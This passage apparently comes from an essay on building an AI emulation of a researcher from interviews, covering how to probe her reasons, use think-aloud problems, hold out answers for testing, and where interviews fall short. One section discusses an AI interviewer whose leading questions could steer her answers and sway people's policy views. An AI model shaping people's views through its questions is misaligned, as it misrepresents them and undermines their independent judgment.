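For each disagreement, the interviewer should ask for her reasons. Suppose she opposes licences because she thinks computing power is a poor measure of danger. The emulation can then predict that she would also doubt other rules that use the same measure, such as a duty to report large training runs. If her objection is instead that small laboratories couldn't afford to comply, she might accept both the reporting rule and a licence with a high enough threshold.

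It also helps to ask Marwick which alternatives she considered and rejected. If she says only that licences are a bad policy, an emulation might give her Halloran's view that they are too weak. That mistake would be much harder to justify if she also explained why she rejects his limit on chip production.

Still, people don't always follow the general rules they state. In the GATE experiment, one participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Marwick might likewise say that she never believes a claim about a network's internals until someone has tested it by altering them. The interviewer could show her a paper that reports the same pattern in ten different networks but includes no such experiment, and ask whether she believes it. If she does, her rule has an exception that her papers don't mention.

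Other problems could resemble her daily work. She might have to choose which of three experiments to run with one month of computing time, saying aloud what she is thinking. Psychologists use such recordings, called think-aloud protocols, to study how people solve problems. The recordings are also a practical way to collect some of the unedited thought that a LessWrong commenter wanted from Yudkowsky.

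Before adding the transcript to the corpus, the builder should set some answers aside for testing. If Marwick answers 60 questions, the builder could give the emulation 45 of her answers and check its predictions of the other 15. Asking her some of the questions again two weeks later would show how consistent she is. If she gives the same answer only 80% of the time, an emulation that matches 75% of her answers is doing very well.

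### What an interview can't supply

On some topics, Marwick may have no view until the interviewer asks for one. She will probably still answer, and the answer may depend on what she read that morning. If this raises the noise variance in the licensing example from 0.25 to 1, the variance that her reply removes falls from 0.71 to 0.43. The interviewer should ask whether she has thought about the topic before, and the emulation should report whether she had. Otherwise it will repeat an improvised remark as confidently as a position she has defended in three papers.

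Much of a researcher's skill is also hard to put into words. Marwick may sense that a result is too clean, or that a project will fail, without being able to say why. Worked problems record some of these judgments, but a two-hour interview leaves time for only a few problems. Her explanation of a choice may also differ from what led her to make it.

An AI interviewer adds a further risk because its questions can presuppose its own default views. Suppose it asks Marwick, who opposes licensing, what safeguards a licensing scheme should include. She might politely suggest two without mentioning her opposition, and the emulation could then cite the transcript as evidence that she favours licences. This error would be harder to catch than an unsupported answer, because the cited passage exists and is in her own words.

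Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for signs that talking to GPT-4 had changed people's judgments and found none. But they compared groups of only 20 to 30 people after five-minute conversations, which is too little evidence to rule out a mild influence on policy views. The conversations in Park and colleagues' study were much longer, and the AI interviewer said almost as much as the participants, about 5,400 words to the participants' 6,500. It also wrote brief notes on each person and used them to choose later questions, so an early misunderstanding could affect the rest of the interview. Marwick's builder can reduce the risk by having a person write the main questions and letting Marwick correct the transcript.

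Some researchers are dead, too busy, or unwilling to help with an emulation. Public interviews can fill some of the gaps, and so can people who knew the researcher, as Kiriluk's mother did for his replica. But a friend who doesn't know what Marwick thinks about licensing may guess from what people like her usually think, just as the model does.

Finally, nobody can ask Marwick about a problem that doesn't exist yet. For such problems, broad questions are more useful than specific ones. Suppose ten policy questions will come up over the next few years. Her view on each correlates at 0.3 with topic A and at 0.4 with her answer about trust in government, and the ten have nothing else in common. Asking about trust removes 0.16 of the variance on each, or 1.6 in total. If the builder foresaw one of the ten, asking about it directly would remove 0.71 on that question but only about 0.02 on each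 of the others, or 0.91 in total.

Even after the broad question, each of the ten would have a variance of 0.75, so the emulation would often be wrong. The software could keep a list of the questions it had to leave open, and the builder could take the most important ones to Marwick every few months. She could use the same meetings to withdraw answers she no longer agrees with.
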